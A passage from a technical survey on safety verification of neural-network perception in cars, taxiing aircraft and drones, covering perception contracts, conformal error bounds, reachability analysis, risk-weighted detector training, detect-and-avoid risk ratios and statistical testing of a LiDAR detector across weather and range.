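4. The contract allows every output closer than that one.

The network's typical behaviour determines the centre of each allowed set, and the safety requirement determines its size. The calculation took between 5 and 23 minutes, depending on the number of cells. Hsieh and colleagues then used a program checker to confirm that the controller's code, not just its equations, meets the requirement for every output in the contract.

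### How often LaneNet stays inside its contract

The proof applies to the real car only while LaneNet's outputs satisfy the contract, so the team measured how often they do. They collected at least 300 images per cell, from roads with two, four and six lanes, by day and at dawn. With 300 images, there is 90% confidence that the true share of outputs satisfying the contract is at most 6.2 percentage points below the measured share.

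In several cells of the finest grid (160 cells), more than 90% of the outputs were within the contract's limits. The share rose when the team used smaller cells or tested only on two-lane roads, but it was close to zero around the centre of the lane. This follows from the requirement. If a car is perfectly centred, any error makes it steer away from the centre and the combined measure grows, so the contract allows almost no error.

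Hsieh and colleagues therefore tried a looser requirement, which lets the combined measure grow as long as it stays below a fixed value. This removed the problem in the centre, but shares remained low in the dangerous states, where the car is far to one side and pointing further outwards.

They found the same pattern with a small robot that drives between rows of crops. The robot hits the plants if it is more than 38 centimetres from the middle of the row. They also forbade headings of more than 30 degrees, because the robot's network becomes very inaccurate at those angles and the robot may not recover. So an engineer needs to know something about where the network fails before writing the list of forbidden states.

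A share of 90% is far from a safety guarantee, because at ten outputs per second, one output per second would fall outside the contract. Most of these would do no harm, since leaving the contract for one step only means that the proof no longer rules out a growing error. Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading the share as the probability that the car is safe, because they sampled states and lighting evenly and a car on a real road meets them in different proportions.

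### Correcting the perception while driving

A car can't check a contract while driving, because the allowed errors depend on its true state, which it doesn't know. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, solve this by inverting the contract, estimating which true states could have produced each perception output. The controller then acts as if the car were in the riskiest of these states. If the camera reports a gap of 20 metres to the vehicle ahead, and the true gap could be anything from 14 to 23 metres, the car brakes as if the gap were 14.

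They tested this in the driving simulator CARLA, using LaneNet to detect the lane and another network, YOLO, to detect the vehicle ahead. A third network estimates the range of possible true states. They trained it on 5,000 pairs of true states and perception outputs from three hours of driving in 20 kinds of weather. The tests combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers into 54 scenarios.

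With perfect perception, the car completed all 54 safely. With the real networks it completed only the nine in clear weather, and in the other 45 it left its lane or hit the vehicle ahead. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe (73%) and increased the driving time by an average of 2.8%.

How much the correction helped depended heavily on the controller. Without it, all three controllers failed in the same 15 combinations of road and bad weather. With it, one was safe in all 15, another in 12 and the third in only 6, although all three used the same perception networks and the same correction.

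Miao and colleagues prove that the corrected car stays safe if the estimated range always contains the true state. In tests on new data, the range contained the true state 91.2% of the time. In each of the 12 scenarios that stayed unsafe, the true state was outside the range at some point.

The proof also assumes that an action that is safe in the riskiest state is safe in every less risky one. This is reasonable for the gap to the vehicle ahead, because braking hard enough for a 14-metre gap is also enough for a 23-metre gap. It is less convincing for lane position, because if the car could be near either edge of the lane, steering away from one edge takes it towards the other.

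*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie et al., 2025) avoids this assumption. Its system guides an aircraft along a taxiway by choosing whether to go left, right or straight on. The perception network outputs a set of possible positions, and a filter called a shield permits only actions that are safe for every position in the set. Sometimes no action is safe for all of them, and the aircraft then has to stop or hand control to the pilot.

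The risks of the permitted actions can also add up. If each action has a risk of at most one in 1,000, the total risk over 100 actions in a row is only guaranteed to be below 10%, and Scarbro and colleagues prove this only for perfect perception. With a real network, they aim for a guarantee about one action at a time. That guarantee would follow easily if the images used to calibrate the network came from the same mix of positions that the aircraft visits in operation, but the shield changes that mix by influencing where the aircraft goes.

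### Error bounds that vary with the state

Hsieh and colleagues decided which errors to allow and then measured how often the network's errors stayed within those limits. Engineers can also start with the measured errors, derive a bound that holds with a chosen probability, and then calculate where the vehicle could end up.

A statistical method called conformal prediction provides such a bound. Engineers record, say, 1,500 test runs, note the largest perception error in each, and sort these values from smallest to largest. The 1,426th value is the bound for 95% confidence. If a new run is made under the same conditions as the recorded ones, its largest error has at least a 95% probability of staying within the bound. Each run contributes only one value, as each encounter does in pedestrian detection, so the errors within a run don't have to be independent.

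A single bound for the whole run is often needlessly large, because a network may be accurate in most places and poor in a few. In *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025) therefore use a search algorithm to divide the vehicle's states into regions, and calculate a separate bound for each. The regions have to share the permitted 5% failure rate. With seven regions and equal shares, each bound may fail in only 0.7% of runs, so adding regions helps only if the errors really differ between them.

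In a follow-up, *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) gave the regions unequal shares and tested the method on two simulated vehicles. One is the car in Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car has to swing back and forth to get up a hill. A network estimates the car's position from blurred images. The other is a one-tenth-scale racing car that takes a corner using LiDAR.

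For both, the team fed the error bounds into a reachability analysis, which calculates all the states the vehicle could be in at each time step. They compared their method with an existing one, in which the bounds vary with the time since the start of the run:

| Vehicle | Error bounds vary with | Result of the reachability analysis | Test runs within the error bounds | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
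| Mountain Car | Position (7 regions) | Widths of the possible positions add up to 4.36 | 95.2% | 256 hours |
| Mountain Car | Time | Widths add up to 5.51 | 94.2% | 48 hours |
| Racing car | Position (9 regions) | Stays at least 21.0 cm from the walls | 97.5% | 213 hours |
| Racing car | Time | Stays at least 20.0 cm from the walls | 94.7% | 198 hours |

Letting the bounds vary with position narrowed the range of possible positions for Mountain Car by a fifth. But with only two regions, the range was wider than with the time-based method. For the racing car, the gain was one centimetre.

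The guaranteed distance to the wall also depends on how precise the calculation is. The number of possible paths grows so quickly that the software has to merge similar ones, and each merge adds states the car can't reach. When Geng and colleagues allowed at most 25 separate paths instead of 300, the computing time fell to 49 hours, but the guaranteed distance fell to 9 centimetres. A proof can therefore fail because the calculation is too coarse, even if the car is safe.

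### The worst possible sequence of errors

Reachability analysis often overestimates where a vehicle could go because the software describes the possible states with simple shapes such as boxes. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) uses a more exact method, which places a grid over all the states and works backwards from the forbidden ones, marking every state from which some sequence of permitted errors leads to failure. The method assumes the worst permitted error at every moment, so the result also covers errors chosen by an attacker if they stay within the bounds.

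They applied it to an aircraft that taxis at 5 m/s and must stay within 10 metres of the centre line. A network estimates its sideways position p and its heading θ from the images of a camera on the wing. The controller then turns the aircraft at a rate of

u = tan(a·p + b·θ), with a = −0.013 and b = −0.44.

For small angles, these numbers give a simple picture of the error limit. If the position is wrong by a constant amount e_p and the heading by e_θ (in radians), the aircraft settles on a line up to

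e_p + (b/a)·e_θ = e_p + 33.8·e_θ

metres from the centre. Each degree of heading error thus moves the aircraft by about 0.6 metres, and a constant error of 17 degrees would take it to the edge even if the position were perfect.

Lin and colleagues took their error bounds from the network's results on simulated runway images. They started with bounds that contain a small share of the observed errors and widened them until the proof failed. An aircraft that starts on the centre line stays on the runway for the 20 seconds analysed if the bounds contain up to 99.68% of the errors. At 99.7%, the original controller is no longer safe, but controllers with other values of a and b are.

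The analysis also shows that if b is too large compared with a, a small heading error lets the aircraft drift far off course while the controller treats it as aligned. If a is too large, the aircraft overcorrects when its position estimate is wrong. Adjusting these two numbers in the controller may take much less effort than retraining the network, and each analysis took no more than two seconds.

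The proof does not cover the remaining 0.32% of errors. If the camera delivers ten images per second, one such error occurs about every 31 seconds on average. A single error is probably harmless because the aircraft moves only half a metre before the next image, but large errors may come in clusters. The 99.68% figure also describes only the test images. Unlike a conformal bound, it includes no margin for the chance that new images produce larger errors.

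In their other example, Lin and colleagues derive a time limit. A lunar rover saves energy by driving with its headlights off, but its position error may then grow by 10 centimetres every second and its heading error by about one degree. For each state, the analysis gives the longest time the rover can drive before it has to switch the lights on.

To compare the analysis with random testing, the team also simulated 10,000 rover drives from each state, with random errors within the same bounds. These tests missed many unsafe states that the analysis found, because a random sequence rarely contains the worst error at every step. However, the grid limits the method to simple vehicles. With 101 points per quantity, the aircraft's three quantities give about a million grid points, and six would give about a trillion.

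### Missed obstacles in automatic braking

A bound on error size makes little sense for a detector that either reports an obstacle or doesn't. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) instead describe the detector by its probability of detecting an obstacle at each distance, and use this to calculate the probability that a car with automatic braking stops in time.

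The detection rate measured in each distance range can make the car look safer than it is. The measured rate may be higher than the true one by chance, and if the rate varies within a range, the average hides the distances where detection is worse. The team therefore replaces each rate with an interval. They calculate a confidence interval from the number of images, then widen it by how much the rate seems to vary within the range, which they estimate by fitting a smooth curve to all the data. A program then calculates the lowest and highest probability of a safe stop across all detection rates inside the intervals.

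Wider ranges contain more images, which narrows the confidence intervals, but the detection rate also varies more within each range.

Cleaveland and colleagues tested the method in CARLA, with a version of YOLO as the detector and a parked car as the obstacle. They collected 181,000 images on 500 drives at a constant speed. In another 500 drives, the car approached the obstacle at 72 km/h from 50 metres away, and it crashed in 330 of them. The crash rate is high partly because the car brakes only while the detector reports the obstacle, and has no tracker to compensate for missed detections.

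The calculated interval contained the probability of a safe stop observed in these drives for every range width tested. An earlier method, which uses the measured detection rates directly, never did. The new intervals were quite wide for large ranges, so a safe car might fail the check.

The guarantee depends on the fitted curve capturing how much the detection rate changes. Cleaveland and colleagues found that it largely did in their tests, but they have not proved this in general. The model also treats every image as a new draw, with a detection probability that depends only on the car's state. As with Salay and colleagues' stopped car, this assumption fails if the detector consistently misses certain vehicles. The tests can't show how much this matters, because the obstacle was always the same red Toyota Prius.

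### Where the guarantees stop

The proofs apply only to the vehicle modelled in the equations. Hsieh and colleagues assume that the car drives at a constant speed and its tyres never slip, and Geng and colleagues also assume no slip for their racing car. In the lane-offset example, a slippery road that halved the effect of steering would reduce k from 0.2 to 0.1, and the error limit would fall from half a metre to zero without any change in the network. Engineers can include slippery roads in the model, but the contract then becomes tighter for dry roads too, unless the car can detect whether the road is slippery.

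The statistical bounds are guaranteed only under the conditions in which engineers collected the data, and not, for example, in weather missing from the recorded runs. They also depend on the controller, because a new one takes the vehicle through different states, where the network may make different errors. Waite and colleagues therefore require all the recorded runs to use the controller under test. All the tests with cars, aircraft and robots reported here used simulated images or LiDAR data.

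The confidence levels are also far below what a vehicle needs. The racing car's corner takes five seconds, and its bounds may fail in 5% of runs. In continuous driving through such corners, the bounds could fail 36 times per hour. Reid and colleagues allow a self-driving car's localisation to fail once in 10⁸ hours. Matching that rate would allow only 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ failures per run, though not every failed bound leads to an accident. Conformal prediction needs at least 1/α − 1 recorded runs for a failure probability of α, which here means about 72 billion runs, or 100 million hours of driving.

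Even that many runs would contain little data on some of the most important states. A well-controlled car is rarely at the edge of its lane and pointing outwards, where it can tolerate the least error. Hsieh and colleagues deliberately placed their simulated car in such states, which would be difficult on a public road. Geng and colleagues used ordinary runs, and some of their regions contained no data. They merged each empty region with the neighbouring region that had the smallest error bound. This is compatible with a 95% guarantee because the vehicle almost never enters the empty regions. But when a car does enter one, something has usually gone wrong already, and its error bound then comes from places where the network performs well.

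## Detecting other aircraft: weighting errors by the collision risk they cause

A perception contract lets the allowed error vary with the vehicle's state. Another approach weights each error by the collision risk it adds and limits the total risk instead of the number of errors. A limit on the number of misses gives the same weight to missing a light aircraft that will pass two kilometres away as to missing one on a collision course.

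In *When and How Severely*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) argue against single limits. They tested a driving model that plans a car's path directly from camera images, adding noise to 1,996 recorded clips and measuring how much it took to make the planned path 15% less accurate for each kind of manoeuvre. Over all clips, the limit was noise level 50. For four of the six manoeuvres with enough data, including stopping at signals, the loss of accuracy stayed below 15% even at level 70, the highest tested. For steering around a parked vehicle, it stayed below 15% only up to level 30, although this result comes from just seven clips.

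Priyadershi and Frtunikj found that the model tolerated more noise at stop signals than in lane keeping. But when noise did change the model's written explanation of its plan, the path went badly wrong more often at stop signals (11.8% of cases) than in lane keeping (2.9%).

### The detect-and-avoid task and its safety target

Pilots have to look out for other aircraft and keep clear of them. A drone has no pilot on board, so it needs a detect-and-avoid system to find other aircraft ("intruders") and steer away from them. Many intruders broadcast their position by transponder, but the drone needs a sensor such as a camera or radar to find the others.

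Collisions are too rare to serve as a measure, so engineers count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet (152 metres) horizontally and 100 feet (30 metres) vertically of each other. The safety target is a risk ratio:

risk ratio = P(near mid-air collision per encounter, with the system) / P(near mid-air collision per encounter, without it)

The risk ratio is 1 for a system that does nothing and 0 for a perfect one. ASSURE's *Detect and Avoid Risk Ratio Validation* (2024), a study for the FAA by a university research alliance, uses 10,000 simulated encounters, of which 2,709 end in a near mid-air collision if nobody reacts. A system with a risk ratio of 0.30 would reduce that number to 813.

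The main standard for small drones is ASTM's *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2025). It covers drones up to 8 metres across that fly slower than 100 knots, mostly below about 370 metres. ASSURE gives its accepted ratio for intruders without a transponder. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) gives the ratio for those with one, along with ICAO's stricter targets for systems equivalent to the collision avoidance system on airliners:

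| Target | Intruder | Highest risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| ASTM | Without a transponder | 0.30 |
| ASTM | With a transponder | 0.18 |
| ICAO | Without a collision avoidance system | 0.18 |
| ICAO | With a collision avoidance system | 0.04 |

For intruders without a transponder, ASTM also sets a ratio of 0.50 for coming within a larger distance, about 600 metres horizontally.

A risk ratio, unlike the hourly limit for trains, doesn't depend on how often encounters happen, but the number of accidents does. ASTM's standard assumes at most one encounter every four days. At that rate, if 27% of encounters would otherwise become near mid-air collisions, as in ASSURE's set, a drone with a risk ratio of 0.30 would still have about seven a year instead of 25.

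### Where the 0.30 comes from

The benchmark is two human pilots who look out for each other. The pilot of a crewed aircraft can hardly see a small drone, so the drone has to avoid collisions as reliably on its own as the two pilots would together.

Underhill, Maki and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model*, simulate such pairs with a formula for the rate at which a pilot spots an intruder:

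λ = β × (A / r²) × exp(−3r/R)

A is the intruder's visible area, r is its distance, R is the visibility, and β is the pilot's attentiveness. Halving the distance more than quadruples the rate. Underhill and colleagues deliberately overestimate how well the pilots then avoid each other, so that the resulting requirement for drones is not too lenient.

ASSURE estimated β from flights with student pilots who did not know the purpose of the test. In the latest series, they spotted 55 of 60 light aircraft, 33 of 79 helicopters and 22 of 50 drones. ASSURE then simulated two light aircraft whose pilots both react. If each makes a standard turn 12 seconds after spotting the other, the risk ratio is 0.58. If they turn three times as sharply after six seconds, the ratio is 0.30. Only four of the 16 combinations of turn rate and delay reach 0.30 or less, so the standard requires a lower risk ratio for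 a drone than most of the simulated pairs achieve. ASSURE considers this a reasonable margin. ASTM's *Revision of F3442-25 Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements*, a project now under way, will review the ratios in light of both studies.

### Two detectors with the same recall

Suppose engineers test two detectors in 1,000 encounters, and the aircraft avoids every intruder it detects. In 900 encounters the intruder passes at a distance, and in the other 100 it is on course for a near mid-air collision. Each detector finds 900 intruders in time, so both have 90% recall.

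| | Misses among 900 distant intruders | Misses among 100 on a collision course | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 98 | 2 | 0.02 |
| Detector B | 60 | 40 | 0.40 |

Both detectors would meet a requirement of 90% recall, but detector B is 20 times as dangerous as detector A and exceeds ASTM's limit of 0.30. Detector A is far below that limit.

### How risk-driven design computes the weights

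In *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022) calculate how much risk each missed detection adds and use this to train the detector. In their simulation, a version of YOLO looks for intruders in camera images. Once it detects one, the aircraft interrogates the intruder to get its position and speed, so missed detections are the only perception errors that matter. This is a simplification, since an intruder that answers such queries would normally have a transponder. A controller then makes the aircraft climb or descend at 8 m/s, or leaves it on course.

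The calculation has five steps:

1. Describe each situation by the intruder's relative height and vertical speed, the controller's last command, and the time left until the two aircraft are too close horizontally.
2. Run an existing detector on 10,000 images to estimate how likely it is to detect an intruder in each situation.
3. Assign a cost to each outcome: 150 minus the vertical distance in metres when the time runs out. A direct hit costs 150, and passing 150 metres above or below costs nothing.
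4. Work backwards from the end of the encounter. For each situation, calculate the probabilities of all possible final costs, once for a detection now and once for a miss now. After that, the detector performs as estimated in step 2.
5. Reduce each set of probabilities to one number, the risk. The weight of a miss is the risk after a miss minus the risk after a detection.

A missed detection has the highest weight when there is just enough time left to avoid the collision. Climbing at 8 m/s, the aircraft needs at least six seconds to gain 50 metres of height. A missed detection 40 seconds before the closest approach does little harm because the detector has many more chances. One that occurs two seconds before also has a low weight, because a detection would come too late.

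For step 5, Corso and colleagues can use either the average cost of all outcomes or the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost of the worst share of outcomes, such as the worst tenth. Suppose that after a missed detection, the aircraft pass at a safe distance nine times out of ten, with a cost of 0, and collide once, with a cost of 150. The average cost is 15, but the average of the worst tenth is 150.

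Corso and colleagues look at the worst outcomes because the probabilities in step 2 describe an existing detector, and the one they are about to train will make different errors. But too much pessimism makes the weights useless. If the calculation always uses the worst outcomes, a collision may look unavoidable in every situation, so detecting the other aircraft would seem to make no difference. In a simpler experiment, where a network tracks a pendulum so that a controller can keep it upright, the most pessimistic setting performed worse than the milder ones. The map of weights they show for the aircraft uses the plain average.

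### From weights to a safer detector

Corso and colleagues use the risk in two ways. They add it to the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × [p × (risk if detected) + (1 − p) × (risk if missed)]

Here λ is a constant that sets the importance of risk, and p is the network's confidence that the image contains an aircraft. Raising p lowers the loss most where a miss has the highest weight. The weights also guide the choice of training images, so the network trains on more of the situations in which a detection matters.

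The detectors were tested in 1,000 simulated encounters, all of which end in a near mid-air collision if the aircraft does nothing. Choosing the training images by weight reduced the number of near mid-air collisions by 33% compared with ordinary training. The new loss alone helped only slightly, and the two together reduced the number by 37%. On a separate set of images, recall rose only from 0.38 to 0.39 and precision, the share of detections that are correct, also hardly changed, so a requirement on either measure would have missed nearly all of the improvement.

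A 37% reduction would meet a safety target of a risk ratio below 0.30 only if the ratio was below 0.48 to begin with. The encounters are simple, with both aircraft flying straight and almost head-on near a single airport. Corso and colleagues assume that false alarms reduce efficiency but don't increase the risk of collision. They can't check this with their test, because every intruder in it is already on course for a near mid-air collision, so no manoeuvre is ever unnecessary. They also leave out trackers and stress that their method does not guarantee safety.

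### Scoring errors by braking and steering

Calculating risk weights requires a controller and a model of the encounters. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* proposes scores for cars that need only recorded speeds and positions. The score of a missed object is the hardest braking it would demand at any moment while the detector misses it. If the object moves at a constant speed and the car approaches it Δv metres per second faster, the necessary braking is

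a = Δv² / (2(R − Δv × t)),

where R is the distance and t a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, an object 50 metres away demands 1.1 m/s², and one 15 metres away demands 4.2 m/s². A miss counts as critical from 4 m/s².

A false object's score is the total speed the car would lose by braking for it while it persists. The object counts as critical if the score is at least 2.5 m/s (9 km/h). A third score is the sideways acceleration the car would need to steer around an object. In one example, avoiding a car ahead in the same lane by braking would have required the maximum deceleration of 10 m/s², but steering around it would have required only about 0.5 m/s² of sideways acceleration.

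The scores can reverse a ranking based on the number of errors. On the public dataset nuScenes, the system AB3DMOT reported fewer false cars than CenterPoint (36,239 versus 40,172), but its false cars lasted longer and would have caused about 50% more total speed loss.

The paper's summary figure is that 65% to 93% of errors fall below the thresholds, which leaves 7% to 35% critical. Its counts for three systems and two datasets show a wider range:

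| Error | Share that is critical |
|---|---|
| Missed car | 19% to 24% |
| Missed truck | 23% to 32% |
| False car or truck | 0.3% to 13% |

Even these shares are too high, because the method ignores lanes and counts any object the car could conceivably hit. About 90% of the critical missed cars on nuScenes were not in the car's path, and at least half of the critical ones were more than 20 metres to the side. Critical missed cars in the car's path made up about 2% of all missed cars. A stricter collision check, which assumes that both vehicles keep their current motion, reduced critical misses on nuScenes from 2,946 to 47, or from 23% of all misses to 0.4%, but it may overlook collisions caused by turning or braking. The scores therefore depend heavily on the collision check. They can help engineers find errors worth investigating, but the paper rules out using them to certify a vehicle.

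### When the planner or the traffic changes

The main objection to risk weights is that they depend on the planner, which controls how the vehicle reacts, and on the encounter model, which describes the traffic. If either changes, the engineers have to derive the requirement again. If Corso and colleagues' aircraft could climb at only 4 m/s, it would need more than 12 seconds, instead of six, to gain 50 metres. More distant intruders would then have the highest weights, and the training data for a detector built for the old controller would have included too few of them.

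In ASSURE's simulations, with the same formula for spotting a light aircraft and only one of the two pilots reacting, the risk ratio ranges from 0.50 to 0.78 depending on how soon and how sharply that pilot turns. Replacing the light aircraft with a helicopter, which is harder to see, raises the ratio from 0.63 to 0.80 for a standard turn after three seconds.

NRC Canada's *Transport Canada Airborne Detect and Avoid Flight Trials 2022/2023* (2024), which covers flight tests of three sensors, concludes that each combination of sensor, drone and airspace needs its own risk ratio assessment. Even for one airspace, engineers have to choose between encounter models. Underhill and Weinert (2021), in *Applicability and Surrogacy of Uncorrelated Airspace Encounter Models at Low Altitudes*, found that these models use different data and assumptions, and that the original ones don't distinguish between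 types of aircraft.

One reply is that fixed limits depend on the same things, although a fixed number makes this easier to forget. The limit in the lane-offset example changes with the steering, and the limit on missed vehicles on the motorway changes with how often harmless traffic masks an error.

Another reply is that computers can redo the calculation quickly. Corso and colleagues' cost calculation took less than ten seconds, while training a detector took about 11 hours. *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2023) also automates the search for requirements. Its software runs a simulator of the complete aircraft and looks for every combination of detector properties, such as detection probability and field of view, that keeps the probability of failure below a chosen limit. The camera team can then work towards those properties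 without studying the controller, and engineers rerun the search if the controller changes.

Such a search can take far fewer simulations than trying every combination. For the pendulum, an exhaustive search took 4.4 million simulations, while an existing statistical method found most of the safe combinations with 5,000. Katz and colleagues developed a more efficient method for the aircraft.

Collecting new evidence takes longer than calculating a new requirement. Under a guide from ASTM (2026), engineers use flight tests to validate their simulation models and then calculate the risk ratio by simulation. If only the planner changes, they might be able to keep the validated camera model and repeat the simulations, as long as the new planner doesn't lead the aircraft into situations the flight tests didn't cover. But if they also retrain the detector, they have to validate the camera model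 again.

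## A LiDAR detector in rain and at long range: testing whether a target is met

A change of conditions can invalidate test results even if the detector and planner stay the same. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, note that the statistical example in ISO 21448 assumes a single environment and doesn't address others. They developed a test to check whether a LiDAR detector that meets its performance target in clear weather or at short range also meets it in rain or at long range.

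### A limit on wrong detections

The detector looks for cars and consists of four PointPillars networks, trained from different random starting points. If at least three of them report a car in about the same place, the software merges their boxes into one detection. It then calculates an uncertainty in one of two ways:

- The spatial uncertainty is 1 minus the average overlap between the boxes. If the boxes overlap by 0.8 on average, it is 0.2.
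- The existence uncertainty is 1 minus the average confidence. If three networks report confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and the fourth finds nothing, it is 0.4.

The software rejects every detection whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold and passes the rest to the planner. For each frame, the engineers calculate the share of these accepted detections that are wrong. To meet the target, the average of these shares must not exceed the limit.

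Patel and Jung chose limits of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% before they saw any results, plus 5% and 10% for exploration. They did not derive these limits from a hazard. At ten frames per second and one accepted detection per frame, the 1% limit would allow 360 wrong detections per hour.

A detector can also meet the target by accepting very few detections, because a frame with no accepted detections counts as having no errors. If fewer than 1% of frames contain an accepted detection, the detector meets the 1% limit even if all of those detections are wrong. Patel and Jung therefore also report how many of the correct detections each threshold accepts.

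### What Learn then Test guarantees

To choose the threshold, they use a method from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*. It works as follows here:

1. List the candidate thresholds from strictest to most lenient, without looking at the data that will decide between them.
2. For the strictest candidate, suppose that its true share of wrong detections is above the limit. Calculate an upper bound on the probability of results as good as those observed (the p-value).
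3. If the p-value is at most 5%, the candidate passes, and the next one gets its turn.
4. Stop at the first candidate that fails, and use the last one that passed.

If a candidate accepts no wrong detections in n frames, its p-value is (1 − limit)ⁿ, as in the zero-failure rule, so the 1% limit requires 299 frames. Accepting any wrong detection raises the number of frames required. A candidate with a measured share of 0.5% would fail the 1% limit on 1,500 frames (p ≈ 0.10) and pass on 2,200 (p ≈ 0.02).

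Trying 100 thresholds would normally increase the chance that a bad one passes by luck. The fixed order prevents this, because the method can select a bad threshold only if the first bad one on the list passes, which has a probability of at most 5%. If the engineers instead divided the 5% equally among 100 candidates, each would need 757 error-free frames.

With at least 95% probability, the chosen threshold keeps the true share within the limit. This guarantee holds for any network, but only if the frames are independent of each other and come from the same mix of conditions as the frames the detector will process in use. Frames from ordinary video are not independent, and rain changes the mix of conditions.

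### Three possible outcomes

Patel and Jung then apply the threshold unchanged to data from the new condition and calculate a 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong detections there. For a limit of 1%, the results could look like this:

| Example interval | Outcome | What the engineers can do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 0.8% | Applicable: the detector meets the target in the new condition | Keep the threshold, if enough real cars still reach the planner |
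| 1.5% to 4% | Not applicable: the detector exceeds the limit | Choose a separate threshold for this condition, exclude the condition from the operating domain, or add a safeguard elsewhere |
| 0.4% to 2% | Not determined | Record more data, and treat the condition as unverified until then |

A separate threshold for rain requires a sensor that recognises rain, and that sensor's mistakes count towards the error limit. If the frames are independent, the probability of a false "applicable" or a false "not applicable" is at most 2.5%. A safety argument that relies on several such outcomes must divide the permitted error probability among them.

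The team used two public datasets, KITTI (3,769 frames from 45 drives) and nuScenes (6,019 frames from 150 scenes of about 20 seconds each). They compared near with far cars, clear weather with rain, and one dataset with the other, in both directions. The boundary between near and far was the median distance of the detections, about 35 metres in KITTI and 21 metres in nuScenes. They randomly split the data five times into one part for choosing the threshold and another for testing it.

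### Results when every frame counts as independent

No condition had enough frames to test a limit of 0.1% or 0.01%. At 1%, one transfer, a threshold on spatial uncertainty chosen on nuScenes and used on KITTI, failed in all five divisions of the data. This transfer changed the detector as well as the place, because each dataset had its own trained networks. The transfer from near to far cars in KITTI failed in one division, and the transfer from far to near cars in nuScenes failed in three.

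At the 1% limit, no threshold failed when moved between clear weather and rain. But the team could not choose a threshold for spatial uncertainty in rain, because they had only about 390 rain frames for this step. With so few, a single frame in which every accepted detection is wrong makes a candidate threshold fail. At the exploratory limit of 10%, thresholds chosen in clear weather failed in rain, and thresholds chosen on near cars failed on far ones, each in at least four of the five divisions for at least one kind of uncertainty. Thresholds moved from rain to clear weather, or from far cars to near ones, all passed.

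The thresholds that met the 1% limit accepted at most 29% of the correct detections. Thresholds chosen in the condition they were tested in typically accepted no more than 33%, so the change of condition was not the main reason. This detector could meet the limit only by discarding most of its correct detections. In nuScenes, it found only 40% of the annotated cars, so a threshold that kept 29% of those would pass about one car in nine to the planner. Patel and Jung conclude that a second target, on missed cars, has to accompany the first.

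Some of these numbers are specific to the experiment. The team trained the nuScenes networks for only half the usual time, and a car that the first of the four networks misses never becomes a detection. The rain scenes also differ from the clear ones in location and traffic, and a "rain" scene may have only a wet road.

### Why AUROC did not show the failure in rain

Researchers often judge an uncertainty measure by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong detection has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

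In rain, the AUROC of the existence uncertainty rose slightly, from 0.844 to 0.856. But with the threshold chosen for the 10% limit, the average share of wrong detections per frame rose from 9% to 17%, mainly because the detector produced more wrong detections in rain. Before the threshold removed any, they made up 33% of all detections in clear weather and 42% in rain.

AUROC can't reflect this, because it compares one wrong detection with one correct one, however many there are of each. Suppose a threshold accepts 80% of the correct detections and 22% of the wrong ones in both kinds of weather:

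| Per 1,000 detections | Clear | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, before the threshold | 670 | 580 |
| Wrong, before the threshold | 330 | 420 |
| Correct and accepted | 536 | 464 |
| Wrong and accepted | 73 | 92 |
| Wrong share of all accepted detections | 12% | 17% |

The threshold separates correct detections from wrong ones equally well in both columns, but the share of accepted detections that are wrong rises by nearly half. The shares in the last row match the 12% and 17% that Patel and Jung measured over all accepted detections together.

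The average per frame rose more steeply because the wrong detections were spread differently over the frames. For example, if one frame has nine accepted detections and another has only one, a single wrong detection makes the average per frame 5.6% if it is among the nine, but 50% if it is the only detection in its frame.

The other failures had partly different causes. At long range, the uncertainty measures became worse at separating correct detections from wrong ones. In KITTI, for example, AUROC fell from 0.915 to 0.845. In the transfer from nuScenes to KITTI, the threshold failed even though AUROC rose from 0.749 to 0.905. The predictions of the networks trained on KITTI differed less from each other, so their uncertainties were lower overall, and a threshold set for nuScenes accepted 25% of KITTI's wrong detections instead of 8%.

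### Why 1,000 frames may be worth little more than ten

All these results treat each frame as independent, which Patel and Jung themselves consider unjustified. Consecutive annotated frames in nuScenes are half a second apart and show the same cars on the same road in the same weather. When the team counted each recording as one observation, only five of 240 outcomes were definite. All five were "applicable" at the 10% limit in nuScenes, and the team could not show with either dataset that the detector met a limit of 1% or stricter.

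A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent observations that a set of related ones is worth:

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of frames, m is the number of frames per drive, and ρ is the correlation between the errors in two frames of the same drive. For 1,000 frames from 10 drives:

| Correlation within a drive (ρ) | Equivalent number of independent frames |
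|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 503 |
| 0.1 | 92 |
| 0.5 | 20 |
| 1 | 10 |

The number can fall below ten if the drives resemble each other, for instance because the same car recorded them on the same day.

Suppose that something about the road surface makes the detector fail throughout one drive in ten. There is a 35% chance that none of the 10 recorded drives has this problem. In that case, the engineers would see 1,000 frames without an error and conclude, by the zero-failure rule, that the error rate is below 0.3%, when it is 10%. If they counted drives instead of frames, they could claim only that the rate is below 26%, which is true.

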